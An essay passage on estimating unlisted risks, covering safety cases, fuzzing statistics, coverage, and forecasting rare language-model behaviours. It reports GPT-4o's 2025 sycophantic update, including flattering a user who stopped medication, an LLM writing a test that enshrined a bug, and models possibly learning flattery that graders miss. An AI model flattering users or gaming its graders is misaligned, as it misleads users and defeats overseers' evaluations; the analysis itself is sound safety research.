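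Haddon-Cave's conclusion about the Nimrod is convincing because the evidence was available before the fire. There were records of leaks, crews knew how they used the duct, and in November 2004 the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod had ruptured. But it is less convincing as a defence of safety cases in general, because if every safety case that misses a danger counts as badly done, no accident can be evidence against the practice. Leveson criticises what people tend to do when they have to write these arguments under ordinary pressures of time and money. A careful hazard analysis without a safety case might have found the same dangers.

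To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare accident rates or the number of hazards found with and without safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases. They reject some criticisms as based on false premises but call others plausible.

### A second argument about confidence

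As one remedy, Hawkins and colleagues propose that engineers write a second argument, called a confidence argument, about how far to trust the safety argument. They say one is needed wherever engineers assert that some claims are enough to support a larger claim, that background material such as a hazard list is appropriate, or that a piece of evidence supports a claim. The engineers mark each of these assertions on the diagram with a black rectangle and attach a separate confidence argument to it.

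Each confidence argument must give reasons to believe the step, show that the engineers have identified the remaining uncertainties, and explain why those uncertainties are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call the gaps in knowledge assurance deficits. For example, if a program must always return a value and nobody has checked whether it can get stuck in an infinite loop, the missing check is an assurance deficit. The program may still be correct, but a reviewer can use the deficit to decide where to look for evidence of a fault.

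An engineer writing a confidence argument about the Nimrod's fire suppression would have had to explain why the evidence for it was trustworthy. The natural way to check would have been to look inside the bay. In a confidence argument about the hazard log, the engineer would have had to justify relying on a list with 30% of its entries unclassified.

A second argument adds length, and Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were already too long and complained that they were padded for their "thud factor". Hawkins and colleagues reply that keeping the two arguments apart makes each shorter and clearer than a single argument that mixes them. Separating them may help a reviewer who reads both, but it would not have helped the officials who signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports.

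In Hawkins's later method, engineers search for challenges each time they divide a claim into smaller ones, before going further. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false. If the claim is that a certain kind of failure cannot happen, a past failure of that kind rebuts it, as the Nimrod's maintenance records rebutted the claim about couplings. An undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt that the argument supports the claim, without showing that the claim is false.

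Hawkins's example is again an insulin pump, with three hazards in its log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The earlier version by Hawkins and colleagues had five, including electric shock. Hawkins calls the new example simplified, so the omission is not a mistake. But neither the diagram nor a challenge to each of its three claims would draw a reader's attention to electric shock, so somebody also has to challenge whether the list is complete.

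### Removing doubts one by one

Eliminative argumentation makes doubts the main subject of the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They start from the idea, which goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, that confidence in a claim grows as people eliminate reasons to doubt it. More supporting evidence adds little if it removes none of those doubts.

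They call a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim could be false, an undermining defeater is a reason the evidence could be bad, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion could be false even though the premises are true.

One of their examples is the claim that a light will come on when somebody presses the switch. Three rebutting defeaters are that the bulb is faulty, that there is no power and that the switch is not connected to the light. An engineer can examine the bulb, test the supply and trace the wire. The engineer also has to eliminate any defeaters of these checks, such as a broken meter.

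They record progress as a pair of numbers. If the engineer has eliminated two of the three doubts, confidence is 2|3, which is a count and not a probability of two-thirds. After the last check it is 3|3. But a team that searched harder, and eliminated nine of the ten doubts it found, would look worse at 9|10 even though it might well know more about its system.

Eliminating every listed doubt justifies the claim only if the list of doubts is complete. In the light example, Goodenough and colleagues recognise that the light might fail for a reason nobody has identified. They add this as an undercutting defeater to the step from the three checks to the conclusion. Inspecting the bulb, the supply and the wire cannot eliminate that doubt. Hawkins and colleagues face the same problem when they ask engineers to identify assurance deficits "as completely as practicable". An engineer could write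 a third argument to show that the list of deficits is complete, but that argument would also have gaps.

The regress does not make the method useless, because part of the search for doubts can be exhaustive. A written argument contains a fixed number of claims, pieces of evidence and inferences, so a reviewer can question every one. The reviewer cannot list every possible reason for doubting each one, but can make sure that no part of the argument goes unexamined. Searching an aircraft for unknown hazards is harder, because nobody can list all the places to look.

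A review of this kind would probably have caught the four false statements about the Nimrod's duct and fuel system, because each was written in the safety case, where a reviewer could have doubted and checked it. The overflow from the blow-off valve would have been harder to find, because the safety case said nothing about it. A reviewer would have had to ask whether fuel could reach the duct in some way the safety case had missed, then talk to crews or search records of earlier leaks. Even a reviewer who never thought of the valve could have asked for a fire suppression system in the dry bay, which might have put out a fire from any source of fuel.

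## Software fuzzing: estimating what testing has not yet found

Nobody can list every place where an unknown hazard might be, but the record of a search can help estimate how much it has missed. Some of the clearest examples come from fuzzing, a way of testing software.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records any crashes. A popular fuzzer called AFL starts with a few sample files, such as images, makes random changes to them and runs the program on each altered file. A crash means the program has a bug. Testers also learn something from a week of fuzzing without a crash, but it is hard to say how much.

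In *STADS* (2018), Böhme borrows a method from ecology to estimate what fuzzing has not yet found. An ecologist surveying insects in a rainforest catches some species hundreds of times and others once, and misses many altogether. Böhme treats each input as a captured insect and the program's behaviour on that input as its species. In his main example, a species is the path an input takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashes. His central hypothesis is that the rare species already found contain almost all the available information about the species still missing.

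### Counting the kinds seen once

The unseen probability is the chance that the next trial shows a kind of failure not yet observed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as Favaro, Nipoti and Teh recount in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014).

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent tests and sort the results into kinds, counting success as one very common kind. Pick any test and imagine that it came last. It would have shown the testers something new only if no other test had the same kind of result, so that this kind appears exactly once in the whole record. The share of tests that would have shown something new is therefore the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of tests. Because the order of independent tests does not matter, this share is also an estimate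 for the next test:

unseen probability ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials)

A kind with probability *p* stays unseen through *n* trials with probability (1 − p)^n, so it contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected unseen probability. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing by *n* gives its expected contribution to the estimate, p(1 − p)^(n−1). For a rare kind, the two contributions are almost equal. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) puts the average error from this difference at no more than 1/n.

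If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in the 10,000 tests, the probability that the next test triggers a kind not yet seen is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. In a million uses that resemble the tests, people would encounter failures of unseen kinds about 1,200 times. Those failures could come from 12 kinds that each occur 100 times, or from 1,200 kinds that each occur once.

This estimate has a margin of error. Writing f₁ for the number of kinds seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average squared error is approximately

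(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

If five kinds of failure each appeared twice, the typical error in the example is about 0.05 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 0.07% or 0.17%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds, but its guarantee is much weaker. With 10,000 trials, the estimate is guaranteed only to be within about 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 26 million trials.

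Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for handling images. The table shows the results after 12 and 24 hours.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
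| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The search would have seemed closer to finished at 12 hours than at 24 if judged by the time since the last discovery. The Good-Turing estimate implies the opposite, and AFL did find new paths much more slowly after the first day.

The number of paths still missing is harder to estimate. Böhme uses a formula from the statistician Anne Chao, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. At 24 hours, with 42 paths seen twice, this gave a total of about 5,200 and suggested that AFL had found 98% of them. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes Chao's formula as a lower bound. Very rare paths can add a lot to the total but almost nothing to the chance that the next input takes a new path.

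### Searches that find no failures

AFL found no crashes in a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, but the probability of a crash may still be above zero. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). When *p* is 3/n, this chance is about e^(−3), or 5%. Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

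After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. To get a bound of one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Testers can use the same rule to test directly whether a list of failures is complete. Suppose they close their list after the first 10,000 tests and then run 10,000 new ones. If every failure in the new batch is already on the list, they can be 95% confident that the unseen probability is below 0.03%. This bound is much tighter than the first batch could give, and it holds for any mixture of rare kinds of failure. But if the testers keep adding new failures to the list and running new batches until one contains no surprises, they can't claim 95% confidence from that last batch alone.

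### Two teams and one set of hazards

A hazard review produces a list rather than thousands of trials, so testers need another method. The clinic example used capture-recapture to estimate how many risks two workshops had missed. The name comes from the way ecologists count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 hazards, or two-thirds. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 20 hazards are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 30.

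Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, as in the clinic example, gives the same answer. Together the two teams found 25 different hazards, so about 5 are still missing.

This estimate can be far too low if some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose there are also 20 subtle hazards that neither team could have recognised. The two lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50.

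The estimate can also be too low if the teams share ideas. If the two teams had worked from the same handbook and had 14 hazards in common instead of 10, the estimate would be about 21. They would also have found 21 different hazards between them, so their combined list would look complete.

### When use differs from testing

The Good-Turing estimate requires the tests to be a fair sample of what comes next, though it does not require every kind of failure to be equally likely. Böhme says that his statistical claims apply only to inputs AFL can generate from its sample files. An attacker does not choose inputs this way, and someone who has read the program's code might easily cause a crash that random changes would trigger once in a trillion tries. Similarly, any number of Nimrod flights without mid-air refuelling would have been no evidence about fuel overflowing during refuelling.

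Fuzzers also change their search as they go. When AFL finds an input that takes a new path, it keeps that input and changes it further, so later inputs depend on earlier ones. Böhme found that this could cause sudden jumps in coverage. Ten minutes into one search, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. His method predicted 71.7% after another five minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. In tests on six programs lasting a combined 8.2 months, the errors in the estimates tended to shrink as the fuzzer tried more inputs.

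Human testers adapt too. A tester who finds one strange failure may try ten variations on it, so a kind of failure that had been seen once has now been seen eleven times. This lowers the estimated probability of an unseen kind of failure, although the chance that a user will meet one has not changed. To avoid this error, testers can use an adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate how many remain.

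The estimate also depends on how testers sort failures. If they merged the 12 kinds seen once into three broader kinds seen four times each, the estimated unseen probability would drop from 0.12% to zero, but it would then cover only failures outside those broader kinds. Testers should therefore choose the categories before looking at the results, and make them narrow enough that one fix would deal with every failure in a category.

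Better statistics cannot remove these problems. *Besting Good—Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates the probabilities of all the kinds together more accurately than Good-Turing does, but it also assumes independent samples from the population of interest.

### Code coverage as a measure of testing

Many software developers judge their tests by code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run. A developer who says a program is well tested because the tests run every line is making a coverage argument. The list is unusually good, since a computer can list every line. The argument's weakness is in the item premise, because a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault.

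Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well a test suite's coverage predicts its ability to find faults. For five large Java programs, they made 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests. They then used a tool to make thousands of copies of each program, each with a small change such as a reversed condition, and counted how many of these changes each suite detected.

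Test sets with higher coverage detected more faults, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, they found low to moderate correlations, and correlations of about zero for one program, Joda Time. They concluded that low coverage can reveal code that needs more testing, but that high coverage does not show that the tests are good. Stricter kinds of coverage, like those required for critical aircraft software, added little information.

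Their method could not measure faults that all the developers' tests had missed. They assumed that any altered copy no test detected behaved the same as the original program, so they excluded up to 35% of the copies. This made the study practical, but some of the excluded copies may have contained real faults.

Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this approach with Chen, Gopinath and others (2020). *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* argues that comparing random test sets of equal size is misleading, because developers write tests to exercise particular behaviour, not to reach a certain number. As they do so, coverage, the number of tests and the number of faults found all rise together. Holding one of these fixed makes the link between the other two look weaker.

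Researchers built sets of tests one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage, and compared them with random sets of the same size. On 231 real faults, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But when the researchers reduced a set that could detect a fault to just enough tests to preserve full coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. Coverage is therefore useful for choosing which test to write next, but reaching full coverage is a poor reason to stop testing.

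Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. When the models wrote tests from correct code, the models whose tests covered more of the code's branches also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The number of tests made little difference. But among test sets from the same model, coverage was only weakly related to finding bugs.

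When the code already contained the bug, coverage was a weak guide in every comparison. In one example, a faulty function reported that two identical pieces of text were different because the program stored them in different formats. A model given this code wrote a test that required that wrong answer. The test ran the faulty line and passed, and fixing the bug would have made it fail. A developer looking only at coverage would have counted the line as tested.

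### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to answer billions. Simple extrapolation does not work when use exceeds testing by so much. Good and George Toulmin extended the Good-Turing estimate to predict how likely new discoveries will be after further sampling, but Favaro and colleagues note that the extended formula becomes unstable once the further sample is larger than the first.

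A language model's answers vary, so a query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it elicits a particular harmful behaviour, even if that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary test. They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

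Jones and colleagues find that −log *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold, where *p* is the highest probability of eliciting the behaviour expected among *n* queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries elicits the behaviour 1 time in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 time in 1,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the trend holds, it would fall to 2.25 at 10,000 queries, or about 1 time in 180, and to 1.69 at 100,000 queries, or about 1 time in 49. The developer can thus forecast a serious risk at 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

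The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests to Claude models for instructions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all forecasts of the worst query in this experiment, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers and checked them for a key word also produced accurate forecasts.

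They also show that a model can be risky at scale even if no single query is likely to succeed. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%.

These forecasts depend on the test queries resembling those the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model but did not test for this. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, still far short of billions.

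A more basic limit is that a developer has to name a behaviour before forecasting it. The method can show that a listed danger remains likely enough to matter, which bears on the item premise, but it can't reveal a danger missing from the list. The Good-Turing estimate, by contrast, gives the total probability of unseen kinds without describing any of them.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of behaviours that developers can name. The method needs fewer samples than ordinary testing because it draws them from a deliberately less safe version of the model. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the real one, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an appearance. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary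 samples without a harmful answer would show only that the probability was below about 60 in 10,000.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts. A developer who publishes such an estimate therefore needs to say which prompts it applies to and show that users send similar ones.

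Researchers have also used methods for counting unseen species to study AI. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge a language model has that has not yet appeared in its output, such as additional theorems. It uses a smoothed version of the Good-Turing approach, designed to be more stable over long extrapolations. *Blind-Spot Mass* uses related statistics to estimate how often machine-learning systems that process sensor data will encounter conditions poorly represented in their data.

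A developer could estimate a chatbot's unseen failures by drawing conversations at random from real use, having reviewers sort the failures into kinds, and counting the kinds that appeared only once. The estimate would cover only failures that the reviewers recognised. If they accepted flattering answers as good, they would record flattery as a success however often it occurred.

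## GPT-4o's flattering update: what optimisation does to unlisted qualities

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after trials suggested users liked the new version. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some replies that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

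### The tests that looked good

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. To update a model, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to how the model uses memory.

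Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also tested the combined model before releasing it, so the problem was not simply the failure of the combination premise that it looks like. The table shows why four kinds of check did not stop the sycophancy.

| Check | Why it did not stop the update |
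|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify it as sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They focused mostly on malicious users trying to do harm |
| Trials with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

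OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the update, and the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's list of pre-release tests therefore omitted a behaviour that its own rules prohibited.

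The user trials could not make up for the missing test, because they measured whether people liked the answers, and people can prefer a version that serves them worse. Even a perfectly fair sample of users, which the statistical estimates from fuzzing require, would not have solved this problem. In experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise (Lee 2026, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*). These people also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again.

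The update did well in automated tests and user trials, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed and identified the decision to put those results ahead of the testers' concerns as the biggest mistake. A company that cancelled a release whenever a tester had doubts would release very little, so the testers' comments were more useful as a reason to investigate. If OpenAI had spent a few days finding out what felt wrong, it might have added sycophancy to its list of tests before the release.

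The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to try some updates with volunteers first. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone else to verify them.

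### Rewarding one quality out of two

A proxy objective is a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what people want, such as user approval in place of a good answer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what can happen when a proxy objective leaves out some qualities people care about.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" assumes that people value several qualities and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and raising any quality uses some of them. The system's reward depends on only some of the qualities and rises with each of those. The system improves its reward step by step until it gets as close to the maximum as the resources allow. Each quality also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

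Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every unrewarded quality ends up at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. Reducing it slightly would free resources that the system could use to increase a rewarded quality. This would raise the reward, so the state was not final.

A small example shows how the damage can stay hidden. Let *a* and *b* be two qualities of a chatbot's answers, say pleasantness and candour. The true value of an answer is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either quality adds less than the one before. Neither can fall below zero, and their sum can't exceed 10. The system is rewarded only for *a* and starts with 2 units of each.

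| *a* (rewarded) | *b* (unrewarded) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Until *a* reaches 8, the system can increase it with spare resources. The reward and the true value rise together, and a developer watching both would have no reason to worry about leaving out *b*. After that, the system can only increase *a* by giving up some *b*. The reward keeps rising while the true value falls, slowly at first and then faster. Losing the first unit of *b* lowers the true value by 0.24, and losing the second lowers it by another 0.84.

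In this example the final state is still slightly better than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns cases that end much worse. It applies when, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. For any level of value, however low, optimisation will then push the true value to that level or below, provided that an omitted quality can fall far enough. This is true whichever qualities the designer leaves out.

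Suppose that *b* can be negative, because advice can be worse than useless, and that the true value is √a + b. If the floor for *b* is −90, the system can raise *a* to 100 by lowering *b* to −90, and the true value drops to −80. A lower floor would make the outcome worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value rises at first, then levels off and drops. The same happens whichever two qualities they reward.

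### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything its reward leaves out. In the two-quality example, *b* would stay at 2 and the system would stop at 8 units of *a*, where the true value is 4.24. Any gain in reward would then also be a gain in true value. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a large and unknown set of qualities is hard to protect. If designers could list all of those qualities, they could have included them in the reward.

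Another remedy is to keep changing the reward. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and reward whichever qualities currently add the most value per unit of resources. With 8 units of *a* and 2 of *b*, a little more *b* is worth twice as much as the same amount of *a*. If people then reward *b*, the system will move towards 5 units of each, where the true value reaches its maximum of 4.47. They have to change the reward again at that point, or *b* will crowd out *a*.

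This works only if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can respond. Without the first condition, a system might destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a*, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. People must also be able to see what is getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but only if all these conditions hold. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts their work among proposals for a third approach, which is to limit how hard a system optimises. Stopping at 8 units of *a* in the example would do this, but someone would have to know when to stop.

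OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode resembles the second remedy. Staff saw how the model behaved in use, withdrew it, and later added a penalty for sycophancy when training its successor.

### How well the theorem fits GPT-4o

The theorem is about a quality with no weight in the reward. In OpenAI's account, however, the main reward signal did discourage sycophancy, and the new signals weakened its influence. Changing the example shows that reducing a quality's weight can be enough to cause harm. Suppose the reward is √a + w√b, where *w* is the weight on the second quality. The table shows where the system ends up.

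| Weight *w* | Final *a* | Final *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 3.16 |

Halving a quality's correct weight does little damage, but cutting it to a tenth is almost as bad as leaving the quality out. So a developer who confirms that a reward "includes" honesty has learned very little unless they also know how much weight honesty gets against everything else.

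The assumption of limited resources is harder to apply, because a chatbot has no fixed budget to divide between pleasing people and being candid with them. The two do conflict when a user is wrong, since a reply cannot both endorse a mistaken belief and correct it. But much of the time a candid answer is also welcome, so there is no trade-off. The theorem also describes what happens when optimisation runs to its limit. OpenAI stopped training well before that, and the theorem does not specify how soon the damage should begin.

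It is also uncertain whether the feedback reward was the main cause. OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On every test of sycophancy, the version trained only on text and example answers scored at least 92% as high as the version also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers. Training on these comparisons, which many researchers had blamed for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

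The study used small open models and comparisons of answers rather than clicks from ChatGPT users, so it does not rule out OpenAI's feedback reward as a cause. GPT-4o also became noticeably more sycophantic in a single update, which calls for an explanation beyond its original training data. But the results make it unlikely that removing user feedback would eliminate sycophancy.

One of Yang and colleagues' results fits the theory better than their title suggests. The last stage of training for the model OLMo 3 rewarded answers that a computer could check. During that stage, the rate at which the model agreed with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%, although nobody was rewarding agreement. Results on the other two tests changed much less, and one fell slightly, so this may be a peculiarity of one model.

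The theorem applies to GPT-4o only as an analogy. It explains why a neglected quality can seem safe in early tests and deteriorate later, and why adding a useful reward can do harm. OpenAI could not have used it to identify sycophancy as the quality to watch.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

When developers notice a bad behaviour, the natural fix is to penalise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that with a powerful optimiser, this may only replace the behaviour with a similar one. He called this problem "nearest unblocked strategy", which is also the title of an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

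His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it finds a better plan: giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the best remaining plan is cocaine. They prohibit every listed drug, and the AI sets out to invent a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to pay people to administer them. Finally, it plans to alter people's brains directly, and the programmers can no longer prevent it.

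Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. The system must be searching for the option that best meets some criterion, so that a similar option can replace a blocked one. There must be too many options for anyone to check every one similar to the blocked one. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check all the others. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly.

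Companies do something similar when a government bans a profitable practice and they switch to one that is barely legal. Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful AI should choose from a list of approved kinds of action instead of avoiding a list of forbidden ones. An approved list can also be incomplete, but the usual result is a missed opportunity.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the argument was sound but applied to a design nobody sensible would build. He thought any system that maximised an explicit goal minus a few penalties would be hopeless for many other reasons. Yudkowsky expected that advanced systems would end up maximising something over a wide range of options, even if their designers intended a different approach.

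A more practical objection is that a trained model can learn a general rule from a few corrections. Stuart Armstrong considers this in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one. The programmers could have the robot work out what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases, instead of adding a rule for each colour. Armstrong asks whether a system could go much further and infer from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it should not imprison small children.

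One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that cover new cases, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another answered that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than "do what they would approve of". Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post.

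Sycophancy is a fair test of this disagreement because OpenAI penalised it in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early trials with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

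The model could not have memorised what those users would write, so the correction generalised to new conversations. The robot in Yudkowsky's story, which learned only about white vases, would not have improved like this, so the story poorly describes how such models respond to ordinary corrections.

A model trained not to flatter people may still learn only to avoid flattery that the grader notices, because both behaviours would get the same training scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raised this worry in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He thought less blatant flattery was a real improvement in the short term, but that targeting one bad behaviour would fail in the long term because the flattery would become harder to detect. If OpenAI used a similar grader for training and for measurement, its figures could not rule this out. A better check would use a kind of test that played no part in training.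 The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, for this purpose, the company built some of its alignment tests after training. It also warns that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Sycophancy tests in 2026

Researchers now have several public tests for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues used three of them, and the table gives the results for the final versions of their three models. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

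| Test | What counts as sycophantic | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Abandoning a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objects | 43% | 68% | 46% |
| Perez | Choosing the side of a debate that matches the user's stated beliefs | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| ELEPHANT | Giving advice that soothes the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise | 75% | 87% | 74% |

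The tests measure different things. SmolLM3 gave up fewer than half of its correct answers under pressure but nearly always took the user's side on matters of opinion. A developer who ran only SycEval would think the model much less sycophantic. A model that picked one of the two sides at random would score about 50% on the opinion test, so we should not expect even a perfectly independent model to score zero.

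Cheng and colleagues, who also created ELEPHANT, compared 11 commercial and open models with people. Lee calculates that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people, who endorsed them 39% of the time. The team also gave the models about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

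*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the choice a person was already leaning towards than against it. Some imbalance is reasonable because people's first inclinations are often sensible, but all the models also tended to flatter people and agree with them. The paper found no trend over time. This is hard to reconcile with the large improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5, unless the improvement was mostly in the blatant flattery that OpenAI's score was designed to detect.

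Anthropic uses a broader method, in which one AI model plays the user in simulated conversations and tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test, and another model scores the results. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes about 2,300 sessions per model, scored on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. The model playing the user can adapt and start again, so it may find problems that a fixed set of questions would miss, but the scoring model still scores only the behaviours on its list.

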